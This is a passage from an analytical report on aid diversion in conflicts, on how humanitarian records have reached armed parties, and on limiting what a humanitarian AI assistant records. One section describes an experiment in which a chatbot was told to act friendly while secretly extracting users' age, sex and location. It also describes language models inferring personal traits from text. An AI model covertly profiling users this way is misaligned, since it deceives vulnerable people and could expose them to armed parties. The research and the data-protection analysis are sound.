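Published estimates of aid diversion in Yemen run from 1 percent to 80 percent, largely because they measure different things. For the low figure, WFP estimated that the seven centres in Sana'a had lost about 1,200 tonnes in August and September 2018, or 600 tonnes a month, and divided this by all the food it provided in Yemen. The figure therefore counts only losses that WFP's monitors had found in one city. WFP could monitor only about 20 percent of its deliveries at the time, so 1 percent is best read as a minimum. WFP had reasons to publicise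 the theft, since it was pressing for biometrics, but also reasons to keep donors from thinking the whole operation had failed. According to UN News' *The ‘abuse of food relief in Yemen’ must end now* (2019), WFP said that nobody could be certain how widespread the problem was.

Journalists asked people whether the food had arrived. CNN (2019) found dozens of areas where the records showed deliveries but many families had received nothing. This is good evidence that the records were wrong, though reporters can't draw a random sample in a police state. A former Houthi education minister told the Associated Press that at least 15,000 food baskets a month in Sana'a went to the black market or to fighters. He was in a position to know, but he had defected, which gave him a motive to exaggerate.

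The 80 percent figure comes from the Counter Extremism Project and covers only Saada province. The organization seems to have calculated it from 2018 Associated Press stories, which reported that about 445,000 people in Saada needed food, that in some months the UN had sent enough for twice that number, and that only a third of the intended recipients got any. If the UN sent food for 890,000 people and only a third of the 445,000, about 148,000, received it, then 83 percent was missing. Measured against the number of people in need, the shortfall is 67 percent.

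Both calculations assume that each family got one ration and no food sat in storage or went to hungry people who weren't on the list. The higher one also assumes that the months with double shipments were typical. The group treats all the missing food as diverted, which suits its case for sanctions. The Associated Press's figures suggest very large losses in Saada, but they can't support a number as exact as 80 percent, and they don't describe Yemen as a whole.

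Donors and agencies have more access than outside groups but publish little. Britain set a 20 percent ceiling on diversion in one of its food programmes in Yemen. A 2023 review recorded that the programme had missed this target but did not give the actual rate. The same year, UNICEF's auditors reported too little evidence that partners were getting supplies to the right people.

### Somalia, Ethiopia and Syria

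In Somalia, businessmen and local staff took more aid than the fighters did. In March 2010, the UN's Monitoring Group on Somalia, a panel that investigated breaches of the arms embargo, estimated that up to half of the World Food Programme's (WFP) food there was diverted. It estimated that local partners and WFP's local staff took about 30 percent, the transport company 10 percent, and the armed group controlling the area 5 to 10 percent. Three contractors held most of the transport business. The panel based these shares on interviews rather than on weighing food, and its job was to look for money reaching armed groups. WFP rejected the estimate as unsubstantiated but stopped giving work to the three contractors.

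A later UN investigation, made public in 2023, found a different method in Somalia's camps for displaced people. Landowners and other local power-holders, known as gatekeepers, let the aid reach families and then made them hand over part of it, in some cases half. An agency's delivery records would still be accurate, because every family on the list had received its money.

In Ethiopia, the government itself ran the distribution of food aid. In 2023, USAID (the US aid agency) and WFP halted this aid because of theft, first to the Tigray region and then to the whole country. USAID described the theft as widespread and coordinated. In a leaked memo, a group of donors said that federal and regional government bodies appeared to be organising it and that army units had benefited. The evidence came largely from visits to 63 flour mills, where inspectors found donated grain.

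USAID was protecting its own money, but its finding is more credible because it accused the Ethiopian government, which Washington wanted to work with. The government called the accusation propaganda. Nobody published the share of aid diverted nationwide, and it couldn't be calculated from the grain found in mills. USAID resumed food aid to refugees that October, after the government gave up storing and distributing it.

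In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024, profited from the gap between the official and market exchange rates. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calculated in 2021 that the central bank had kept 51 cents of every aid dollar changed at the official rate in 2020, or about $60 million in total. The loss on each dollar is easy to check because both exchange rates were public. The total is less certain because the researchers had to infer from UN purchasing records how many dollars agencies had changed.

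Procurement was a second source of income for people close to Assad. In 2022 two Syrian research and advocacy groups examined the 100 largest private suppliers to the UN in Syria in 2019 and 2020. They found that about 23 percent of the money went to companies whose owners were under American, European or British sanctions. The UN is bound only by Security Council sanctions. Both groups campaigned for accountability for the government's crimes, but they used published contracts, so others can repeat their analysis, which is not possible for most figures on diversion.

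Syrian officials also seized aid directly. In March 2018, government security officers removed most of the medical supplies from a convoy bound for besieged Eastern Ghouta. They could do so because the convoy needed their permission to leave.

### Gaza: three accounts of the same aid

Israel and the UN disagreed in 2025 about who was taking aid in Gaza and how much. Israel accused Hamas of stealing it on a large scale, while the UN blamed most of the losses on hungry crowds and armed gangs. USAID, which the Trump administration was then dismantling, reviewed losses of American-funded supplies, and Reuters published the findings in July.

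| Account | Claim | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military | Hamas took up to 25 percent of aid for its fighters or for sale | Intelligence reports that outsiders can't examine | Israel was at war with Hamas, controlled the crossings and wanted to replace the UN's system of delivery |
| United Nations | Looting was severe, but there was no evidence of systematic theft by Hamas | Truck tracking and staff reports. From mid-May to early August 2025, crowds or armed people stopped nearly nine in ten of the trucks it tracked | The UN was defending its own system of delivery and needed to keep working in areas that Hamas ran |
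| USAID | No report showed Hamas benefiting from American-funded supplies | 156 incidents of loss or theft that its partners reported between October 2023 and May 2025 | The partners depended on American money and had reason to avoid reporting that Hamas had received any |

The USAID analysis is the most open about its data, but its evidence is weaker than either side's supporters have suggested. In 63 of the 156 incidents the partners didn't know who was responsible, and in another 35 they blamed armed people. Hamas could have been responsible for some of those 98 incidents. The analysis also attributed at least 44 incidents directly or indirectly to Israeli military action, such as when the army made convoys use a dangerous route. The State Department disputed the conclusion and said that videos showed Hamas looting aid.

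Israel's figure is harder to assess because outsiders can't check how the military reached it. It is also hard to reconcile with a *New York Times* report from the same month, in which senior Israeli military officials said the army had found no proof that Hamas systematically stole from the UN. The UN's truck data covers only part of the war and shows more clearly where aid was lost than who ended up with it. This evidence doesn't establish that Hamas stole UN aid on a large scale, but it doesn't rule out smaller thefts or taxes on goods after they reached the market.

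### What carries over to an AI service

In most of these cases, the party that diverted aid could do so because it held a position of control. An agency that thinks mainly about hackers and stolen phones would be preparing for the less common kind of theft, the equivalent of the Hajjah raid.

An AI assistant may not have a formal beneficiary list, but other criteria still determine whom it serves. It may accept only certain phone numbers or identity papers, cover only some districts, or prioritize requests it classes as urgent. A local authority that offers to confirm who counts as a displaced person is offering to decide who gets served. An auditor should ask who supplied each criterion, and whether anyone has compared the people who use the service with the people who need it. WFP made that comparison when it surveyed registered families instead of relying on its partner's records.

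Local partners matter just as much, because they may supply the moderators, the translations and the news about which clinics are open, and the agency can't easily replace them. The 2023 tender in Yemen suggests also checking whether the service's auditors needed the armed party's approval, since a clean audit is weak evidence if they did.

Control over permission gives an authority power over every other part of an aid operation. A state or an armed group can withhold a licence, block an app or refuse a visa. It can also imprison staff, as has happened in Yemen. In January 2021 SCMCHA banned UN and charity workers from organising or joining online studies, workshops or monitoring without its approval. Such a rule could easily be extended to cover a chat service and the people who check its answers. Taxes and exchange rates will probably matter less for an AI assistant, because little money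 passes through it.

The conversation log was the greatest worry in the invented district, and the record of aid diversion suggests that an armed party could get it without breaking in. Encryption and strong passwords don't stop moderators chosen by an armed party from reading the messages, because moderators are authorised to see them.

The biometric dispute also shows that a safeguard is weak if it needs the consent of the party it is supposed to restrain. WFP was already using the technology in Aden, but in Sana'a it needed the agreement of the authorities whose lists it wanted to check. For each protection in an assistant's design, the agency should therefore ask whether an armed party could block it by refusing a permit. An armed party can usually block independent monitoring visits this way, but the agency can store less data without anyone's approval.

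## How records kept for aid have reached armed parties

The Yemen dispute was about a register that did not yet exist in Houthi territory. In other conflicts, records that agencies and donors had already compiled have passed to armed parties or come within their reach. The cases below involve refugee registers, government payrolls, files on missing people and camera images. None involves an AI assistant's log, but such a log can hold many of the same facts, and an armed party could get it in the same ways.

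Accounts of such cases often blur three separate claims: that an armed party could have obtained the data (exposure), that it did obtain the data (acquisition), and that someone suffered as a result, for example through arrest (harm). Harm is the hardest to prove, because people who make arrests rarely explain how they found the person.

### Official sharing: Rohingya refugees

Between 2016 and 2021, persecution in Myanmar drove more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and that June the two began jointly registering the refugees. They collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's home in Myanmar. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

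Bangladesh also wanted the data so that Myanmar, which the refugees had fled, could check who had lived there and might return. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh gave Myanmar lists of at least 830,000 names, along with biometric data, between 2018 and 2021. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints.

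The dispute is about whether the refugees consented to sharing their data with Myanmar. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had believed the registration was only a headcount and a way to get the card. The other man said an official had asked whether Myanmar could have his data, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Staff typed in the answers and handed out a receipt in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of the three noticed on his way home that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar, although nobody had asked him.

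UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. According to UNHCR's *News comment* (2021), staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice, and gave the same aid to those who refused. The agency also argued that recording where people had lived would protect their right to go home, since most had no papers showing where they came from. It conceded to Human Rights Watch that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

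The interviews can't show how many refugees misunderstood, because the 24 people interviewed were far from typical. Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, compared with about 5 percent of the people on the lists. But UNHCR's own public statements were confusing. When refugees protested in November 2018 that Myanmar would see their data, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had left out the context. The agency has said that the vast majority consented, but not how many refused. Very few refusals from people who had just fled Myanmar's army would suggest that many didn't understand the question or didn't feel free to say no.

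All 21 people whom Myanmar had cleared hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them back. At least 12 of them were on lists that drew on UNHCR's data. Their flight is a documented harm, even though Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return by June 2021. UNHCR said its own monitoring had found no harm. One refugee learned he was also on a Myanmar list of suspected members of an armed group and feared his clearance was a trap, but there is no evidence that Myanmar used the registration data to put him on that list.

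When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, it also gained whatever records the previous government held. According to Burma News International's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*, Myanmar had checked about 354,751 people by January 2026 and accepted 253,964 of them as former residents. Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament that it was still too dangerous for them to return.

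More Bangladeshi state bodies are gaining access to the Rohingya data. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists those that will be able to see it through a new government database, including the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecoms regulator. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* dates this change to 2026. The Election Commission wants to catch Rohingya who register as Bangladeshi voters. It agreed on access in March 2025 but was still waiting that August, according to bdnews24.com's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025).

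UNHCR says the change adds no new categories of data and that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. It also warns that refugees who refuse to let their data be processed may lose their registration and, with it, their aid. Bangladesh plans to let registered refugees buy SIM cards legally. This would make their lives easier, but it could also let an official match a phone number to a name, a family and a photograph. An AI assistant that stored only phone numbers would then give its users very little anonymity.

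### A change of power: Afghanistan

A government that an aid agency trusts with its data may later fall. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published the following March, examined six systems that foreign governments and institutions had helped build or pay for. These were state and military systems rather than beneficiary lists, but an aid register kept on a ministry's servers would have passed to the Taliban in the same way.

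| System | What it held | What is known of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Ethnicity, religion, profession, fathers' names, fingerprints and iris scans | The Taliban control the government that ran it. Authorised staff in Kabul could open any record |
| US military biometric database | Records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Fighters reportedly captured some handheld scanners, each able to store several thousand profiles |
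| Afghan military and police biometric database | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Addresses, relatives, and two people who had vouched for each recruit | Accounts conflict. One former official said the Taliban had it, while a former adviser said that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details about its staff | A former official said the Taliban had seized the equipment, but Human Rights Watch couldn't verify this |
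| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' addresses, families, cars and biometrics | Judges were convinced that the Taliban could open it, but nobody has confirmed this |

The strongest account of the Taliban using biometrics comes from a former military commander. Taliban fighters detained him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his fingerprints and irises with an American device of a type the Taliban had captured, and told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed that he had served. The scan found no match. His account is good evidence that the Taliban wanted to use biometrics to identify people who had served, but it suggests that the data they could search was incomplete.

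The evidence of actual harm is weaker. Judges shared a second-hand report from a Telegram group that fingerprints had identified a colleague in Bamiyan, whom the Taliban arrested at a passport office. Another judge said that fighters looked for her at her mother's house, an address recorded only in the Supreme Court's system. That suggests they got it from the system, though a neighbour or former colleague could also have told them. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first months of Taliban rule, but didn't trace any of these cases to a database.

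Earlier reports also don't prove that a particular record led to a particular death. In 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that Taliban fighters were stopping buses and using biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces, whom they killed. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, it is unclear where the fighters got the data. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* reports similar uncertainty about the systems left behind in 2021. The data was certainly exposed, and the Taliban probably acquired some of it.

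Human Rights Watch asked the United States, the European Union, the World Bank and several companies what they had done to protect the data and warn people. Only one company answered, and it asked Human Rights Watch not to publish its reply. Without answers, people in hiding couldn't learn which of their records the Taliban held or judge how much danger they were in.

The Taliban also put pressure on people who could give them access to the systems. They detained two senior employees of the company that maintained one system to make the company keep it running, but the company refused, according to a person who knew one of the employees well. They also ordered a court administrator to hand over his password to a separate system of criminal cases. An agency that evacuates without its AI assistant's administrators could expose them to the same pressure.

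Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier. A former deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the judges hid their profession. Users of an AI assistant may also give a false age or village to protect themselves. Their caution is sensible, but they may then get the wrong advice, and an agency's figures on whom it reaches may be wrong.

### Intrusion: the Red Cross breach

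The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies run Restoring Family Links, a service that looks for people separated from their families by conflict, disaster or migration. On 9 November 2021, intruders broke into the servers that held its files. The ICRC confirmed the breach 70 days later, on 18 January 2022, and announced it the next day. According to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022), the files covered more than 515,000 people, including detainees and missing people, and came from at least 60 national societies.

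The ICRC (2022) later acknowledged that its staff had not installed a critical security update in time. The intruders had written code to run only on these servers, which is why the ICRC calls the attack targeted. Once inside, they disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators, so they could read the data even though it was encrypted. An intruder could read an AI assistant's encrypted logs in the same way.

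The intruders had access to names, locations and contact details, and the ICRC says it must presume that they copied this data. It did not identify the attackers, who never made contact or asked for a ransom. Their tools were of a kind used mainly by well-resourced groups, which are often but not always linked to states. No public evidence therefore shows that an armed party has the files. As of June 2022, the ICRC did not know of any of the data being published or sold, but this is only slightly reassuring, since an intelligence service would have good reason to keep such files secret.

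The harm the ICRC could document was to the service itself. Before the breach, the Red Cross and Red Crescent network reunited an average of 12 missing people with their families each day. The ICRC had to shut down the systems behind this work, and teams used workarounds until the systems were safe to restart. The ICRC also had to warn people by phone, letter and public announcement, and sometimes sent staff to remote communities to tell them in person. An agency that has only a phone number for each user would find it harder to warn people, because a text message about a breach could reveal to anyone holding the phone that its owner had asked for help.

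### Collection at the point of aid: Gaza

In Gaza, the concern was that an armed party could watch people as they collected food. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American organisation backed by Israel, opened its first distribution site on 26 May 2025. It had promised to distribute food based on need, with no eligibility requirements. But Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025) cited reports that recipients would have to pass biometric screening and facial recognition.

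Safe Reach Solutions, the American company that ran the sites, was meanwhile hiring former intelligence agents to analyse images from cameras, drones and satellites, according to Blau and Czerny's *US security firm overseeing Gaza aid also conducting intelligence operations* (*Revealed*, 2025). Internal messages suggested that part of the job was to identify Hamas operatives and armed people.

The most detailed claims come from two American security contractors who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025). Both said American analysts and Israeli soldiers sat in a shared control room on the Israeli side of the Kerem Shalom crossing and watched live footage from the sites. One said some cameras had facial recognition software, which displayed the name and age of anyone already in the system. He also said staff had orders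 to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", and that these photographs went into the database.

The Associated Press couldn't verify the contractor's account of facial recognition. Its reporters saw live images from the sites, some labelled "analytics". The contractor said this label marked the cameras that used facial recognition. The reporters also saw an internal company report from June about a card with photographs, taken at the sites, of Palestinians the company considered persons of interest.

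Safe Reach Solutions said that it had never used biometrics and that claims it gathered intelligence were false. It said it only coordinated its movements with the Israeli authorities, as every aid group in Gaza must. An Israeli security official said that the army neither developed nor operated security screening systems within the sites. That denial doesn't rule out a contractor running such a system, or soldiers watching from a control room across the border.

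The internal report is good evidence that the company singled out and photographed people who came for food, which is hard to reconcile with its denial that it gathered intelligence. The claim of facial recognition depends much more on one anonymous witness. Two witnesses described soldiers watching the footage, which would mean an armed party had acquired it, but neither could trace what happened to the information afterwards. Palestinians died in shootings near the sites, but none of this evidence connects a death or an arrest to the images.

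People at these sites had to have their faces recorded to get food. Users of an AI assistant have slightly more choice, because they can often ask about a clinic without giving a name. They lose that choice if the assistant requires a photograph or identity number before answering.

### Lists as a condition of access

An authority can make aid groups hand over a list before it lets them work, which gives it information without cameras or hackers. Israel's 2025 registration rules ask international aid groups for lists of their staff. Registration also determines whether a group's foreign employees get recommendations for visas and work permits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*.

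Israel then moved to suspend 37 international groups in Gaza, according to al-Rozzi's *Israel Continues to Dismantle the Humanitarian System That Keeps Gaza Alive* (2026), written nearly a year later. The Irish branch of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF Ireland) argued in *Israel’s threat to withhold registration for NGOs* that withholding registration was meant to block aid and violated international humanitarian law. Aid groups took the matter to Israel's High Court, which urged them to withdraw their petitions. In June 2026, Hamas condemned the court for rejecting a petition against the rules, according to *حماس* (2026), a report by the Palestinian news agency Safa.

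A government at war has an understandable reason to check whether aid workers belong to its enemy, and aid groups don't want to employ fighters either. But these lists go to a party that is fighting where many of the staff live. Employees who refuse to be named may lose their jobs, and a group that supports them may lose its access, so their consent is little freer than that of a refugee who needs a Smart Card. The consequence documented in these reports is the move to suspend the groups, and none of them describes an arrest or attack that resulted from a staff list.

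The staff list of an agency that runs an AI assistant could include the moderators and administrators who can open the log. An armed party with that list would know whom to threaten, even if the agency refused to hand over any conversations. This makes the list sensitive, though it may look less so than a list of users.

### Humanitarian data in military platforms

Armed forces increasingly use software that combines data from many sources and links records that share a detail, such as a phone number, a place, a time or a face. If an assistant's log contained only phone numbers and questions, an army that also had the phone company's subscriber list could match each question to a subscriber's name. A record that looks harmless on its own can become dangerous when combined with others, so an agency can't judge the risk from its own files alone.

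*Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), an article on the ICRC's law blog, describes platforms that combine military intelligence, maps, open sources and humanitarian data. It doesn't name any humanitarian dataset, so "humanitarian data" could equally mean confidential files on individuals, published population figures or the locations of hospitals. The article also notes that there is little public documentation of the military uses and technical details of such tools.

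Some of this data can protect civilians. Geairon explains how software could estimate how long an attack on an electrical substation would cut power to hospitals and water pumps, which commanders have to consider before they strike. Databases often leave out the informal routes that bring in aid, so planners may underestimate the harm of blocking them. An agency may therefore have good reason to give an army a hospital's location, but not its patients' names, even though the location could also help an army that wanted to attack the hospital.

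In Gaza, the worry is that one company works on both aid and war. The American data analysis company Palantir entered a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024, according to Who Profits, a research centre critical of companies involved in Israel's occupation. IMEMC, a Palestinian news outlet, quotes a Drop Site News report that Palantir also has a permanent desk at the American-led Civil-Military Coordination Center in southern Israel. Three diplomatic sources said it provides the technology for tracking aid deliveries and distribution in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *US firms will help Israel spy on and target Gazans* reports that the American technology company Dataminr is also present.

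These reports are good evidence that Palantir works for both sides of the operation, but they don't show that data passes from one to the other. A system that tracks trucks also may not hold the names of the people who receive the food.

Opinio Juris' *The Cost of Aid* (2025) cites reports that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that another system used phone surveillance to time strikes on people's homes. The article warns that aid could become part of battlefield intelligence if images from the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation's sites fed into the same systems, but it presents this as a possibility, not a finding.

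Devidal made the broader point in 2024 that others can use an aid operation's data to watch or persecute people. A conversation log would be especially useful for this because questions like Abbas's about a passport can reveal plans that a registration form doesn't record. In a small village, such details could identify a family even if the agency removed all names and phone numbers.

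## Deciding what an assistant may record and keep

An armed party can't seize, demand or copy a record that doesn't exist. But the people who use the service sometimes need its records, for example when a patient has to start again with a new caseworker or a family wants to complain about a refusal. The designer therefore has to decide what each kind of record is for before the service opens.

### Why a conversation reveals more than a form

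An agency chooses the questions on a registration form, but people talking to an assistant can also volunteer information it didn't ask for. Suppose a woman writes, "My son is hiding from the draft and my mother's insulin runs out on Friday. Is the clinic behind the flour mill open?" The assistant needs only the last sentence. But anyone reading the log can learn that a man is evading the army, that his grandmother has diabetes, roughly where the family lives, and when someone will probably visit the clinic. Neither the man nor his grandmother ever used the service. *Mobile messaging apps* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of the Red Cross handbook on data protection, warns that people may use a channel meant for public health information to report sensitive personal matters.

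According to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, the makers of KoboToolbox, a platform for collecting survey data, are developing AI interviewers that ask for clarification when an answer is incomplete. This could be very useful in an Ebola outbreak, but every clarification also makes the record more detailed.

A voice message can reveal the speaker's accent, approximate age and surroundings, and someone could compare it with another recording to identify the speaker. A photograph of a damaged identity card shows a face and a number, and the file may also contain the time and location. Metadata includes the phone's identifiers, both parties' numbers and the time of each message. Many countries require people to register their SIM cards, so a phone number can reveal its owner's name.

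People's movements are also very distinctive. Marelli's chapter cites a study of 1.5 million phone users over 15 months, in which four data points, each giving an approximate place and time, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. To link one of those records to a name, someone would still need to know from another source where the person had been.

A language model can also infer things that the user never states. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users, an average of about 11 comments each. They asked each model to guess up to eight traits, such as age, income and location. In one illustration, GPT-4 identifies Melbourne from a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85.5 percent of its first guesses correct. The researchers estimated that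 using the models cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

The researchers scored the models against their own reading of each profile and counted only traits they felt quite certain about, so the result doesn't mean that a model can profile 85 percent of people. A model would probably do worse with a dialect and a district that rarely appear in its training data. The study used models from 2023, though, and current ones are far more capable. A local intelligence officer would notice many of the same clues unaided, but software can read 100,000 conversations, which no office has the staff to do.

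In a second experiment, Staab and colleagues instructed a chatbot to be good company while secretly finding out its users' age, sex and place of residence. The users were also software, instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59 percent of the facts correctly. Real people might be more or less careful. An armed party that controlled an assistant's standing instructions could try the same thing, and users might see only friendly questions.

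### How three ordinary facts can identify one person

Imagine a camp of 20,000 people and a log with no names or phone numbers. One entry shows a language that 10 percent of the camp speaks, an illness that affects 1 percent, and a block that houses 5 percent. None of these facts looks very revealing, since 2,000 people speak the language, 200 have the illness and 1,000 live in the block. If the three are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, the expected number of people with all three is:

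20,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

This is an average for a camp of that size before anyone has read the log. Anyone who reads it learns that at least one such person exists, and the remaining question is how many others there are. About 100 people in the block speak the language, including the user. Each of the other 99 has a 1 percent chance of having the illness, so the chance that none of them has it is 0.99 to the power of 99, or about 37 percent.

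An armed party that also knew who in the block was ill would therefore identify the right person more than a third of the time. In most other cases it would have two or three candidates, few enough for a commander willing to arrest them all.

In a real camp, the facts are rarely independent, because people tend to live near others who speak their language. In the table, the illness stays at 1 percent and only the number of speakers in the block changes.

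| Speakers of the language in the block | Other people expected to match | Chance that the user is the only match |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as independence implies | About 1 | 37% |
| 900, because the camp housed the community together | About 9 | 0.01% |
| 10, because the community lives elsewhere | About 0.1 | 91% |

In the second case, the user is harder to pick out, but the whole community is easier to find because the block number alone shows which language most residents speak. In the third case, the user is almost certainly the only match, although the camp-wide percentages haven't changed.

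Illness can also cluster within households, so the matches may all belong to one family, which a longer list would not protect. Extra details narrow the search further. If the user mentions a trade shared by one person in ten, the expected number of other matches in the first case falls from one to 0.1.

To judge a record, the agency therefore has to count how many people share its combination of facts, even if each fact is common on its own. Even then, it can't know what else an armed party has learned from neighbours or a clinic's files.

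### What the guidance covers

*Basic Principles of Data Protection*, another chapter of the Red Cross handbook's third edition, tells agencies to separate what is "nice to know" from what is "necessary to know". The UN system's common guidance, *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), likewise limits data to what a defined purpose requires. It comes from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), where UN agencies and other aid organisations agree on policy.

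Both documents recognise that data can endanger people without naming them. In the handbook's example, an agency publishes aerial images and the number of people fleeing an attack, and an armed group uses this information to find them. *Not child's play* (Radu and Olliaro, 2023) warns that data on households headed by children would show abusers where to find unsupervised children. An assistant's weekly report on who asks for help could also reveal where these children are.

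The IASC guidance is not a compliance standard, and where its principles conflict with the law that applies to an agency, the law takes precedence. In a war, an armed party may make that law. UN agencies and the Red Cross have legal immunities that let them follow their own data rules, but a charity is usually subject to local law. An authority may therefore find it easier to demand a log from a charity than the same log from a UN agency.

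The IASC guidance also does not cover back-office data such as personnel files, so it may not cover the list of people who can open an assistant's log.

OCHA has its own stricter rules. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* set a minimum standard for OCHA's staff and also cover data that other organisations manage in activities OCHA coordinates. A charity that runs an assistant independently would be bound by such rules only if it chose to adopt them.

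### Collecting less

The first decision is **whether to ask for information at all**. An assistant can list the opening hours of every clinic in the district instead of asking where a user is, so the agency has no location to protect. The answer will be longer and less precise, which is a burden for someone who reads with difficulty or needs help within the hour. Users will also volunteer things nobody asked for, like the woman with the son in hiding. A short notice before the first message can tell people what to leave out, but some will ignore it or be too frightened to edit themselves.

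Asking for consent doesn't remove the need to decide what an assistant may record and keep. Radu and Olliaro point out that people may agree because they would otherwise get no support. The Rohingya registration raised the same worry.

Sometimes an organisation should not collect the data at all. Marelli recounts that before South Africa's 2016 municipal elections, the non-profit Africa's Voices Foundation surveyed young people through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It obtained consent and stored the answers securely, but it couldn't control what the two platforms did with information about voting. It decided not to run a similar project again unless it understood the privacy risks beforehand.

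Information collected for one purpose can also be used for others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany's Luca app recorded visitors' contact details so that health offices could warn them about infections. The police later obtained some of this data, despite the safeguards. Other contact-tracing apps checked each person's encounters on their own phone and sent the central server only random numbers from infected users, so the police had much less to request.

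**Removing names before a message reaches the model** limits what the model provider receives. Software searches each message for names, places, dates and numbers, and replaces them before sending the text on, much as Diia.AI does. The filter can remove details the assistant needs to answer well. Without "behind the flour mill", for example, the assistant can't tell which clinic the woman means. The filter may also miss names in languages it handles poorly.

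Even a filter that works as intended can leave clues to personal traits in the text. When Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to 55 percent. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent for the traits that human readers had found easiest to spot, but only from 69 to 62 percent for the hardest. The tool mostly removed what people had stated outright, so GPT-4 could still infer traits from their choice of words and passing references.

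The original message may also remain on the agency's own server. Some agencies replace each name there with a number and keep the key elsewhere. According to *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, this is good practice but not anonymisation, because someone can still connect the record to a known person.

**Anonymous use** means people can get help without an account, a name or an identity number. Someone who steals the records then gets the questions but no list of users. Anonymity also makes it harder for the agency to call someone back, continue a case or warn people about a breach. Giving each user a random case code that only the user keeps partly solves this, but people lose codes, and a soldier who finds one on a phone could use it to open the case.

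A messaging app passes on the sender's phone number, which can identify them even if the assistant never asks for a name. A public web page that needs no login avoids this. But the mobile network may still see that the phone visited the agency's site, and the facts in the message may still identify the sender, as they did in the camp.

### Keeping less, for less time

**Retention periods** limit how much data an armed party can take at once. The Red Cross handbook recommends a fixed period for each category of data, such as three months or a year. If an agency can't tell at the start how long it will need the data, it should set an initial period, review the need when it ends, and renew only for a limited time. Marelli advises deleting chat histories regularly, for example once staff have extracted the information they need.

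A shorter retention period greatly reduces what a soldier can get by seizing the server. A service that receives 1,000 messages a day holds 365,000 after a year if it keeps them all, but only 7,000 if it deletes them after a week. It protects much less against an intruder who stays in the system. The Red Cross took 70 days to confirm its 2021 breach. In that time, an intruder in this service could copy the 7,000 messages already there and 70,000 new ones as they arrived.

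Deletion has drawbacks too. Staff lose evidence of mistakes, and a displaced person who gets back online after a month may find their conversation gone. Complete deletion is also difficult. *Basic Principles of Data Protection* tells agencies to delete every copy, including those held by partners, and warns that a computer's ordinary erase function may leave data behind. It also tells them to make regular backups, which they need where the power often fails. These backups must expire on the same schedule as the log, or they will still contain the deleted records.

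The user's phone holds another copy of the conversation. According to Marelli, forensic tools can recover messages that the owner thought were deleted, and some authorities treat merely having an app such as WhatsApp as a sign of subversion. Disappearing messages offer more protection, but they can erase a clinic's address before the user gets there.

Under a **zero-retention contract**, the provider running the model doesn't store messages after processing them, so a thief or court can't later obtain them from the provider. The provider therefore has less evidence when it investigates a fault or looks for misuse, and features that depend on saved files or past conversations may not work. The provider still reads the text while answering, and the contract doesn't cover the agency's log or the messaging platform. Outsiders can't easily confirm that the provider deleted the messages.

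The exact wording matters because a company may offer different terms for its public chatbot and for the service it sells to organisations. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative observes that few organisations really read these terms, let alone negotiate them. Before launch, someone should find out:

- which product and which features the promise covers
- how long the provider keeps text by default, and whether it uses that text for training
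- whether safety reviews or court orders are exceptions
- which other companies receive the text
- how much notice the provider must give before changing any of this.

An agency should check these terms again at every renewal and whenever it adds a feature such as voice messages. Any promise that matters to users' safety belongs in the signed contract, because a company can revise a web page at any time.

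### Controlling where the text is readable

**Encryption** turns text into a form that only someone with the right key can read. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable even to the messaging company, but some channels offer less protection than users expect. Marelli notes that most automated accounts on services such as Telegram lack it, even though Telegram offers it for some private chats.

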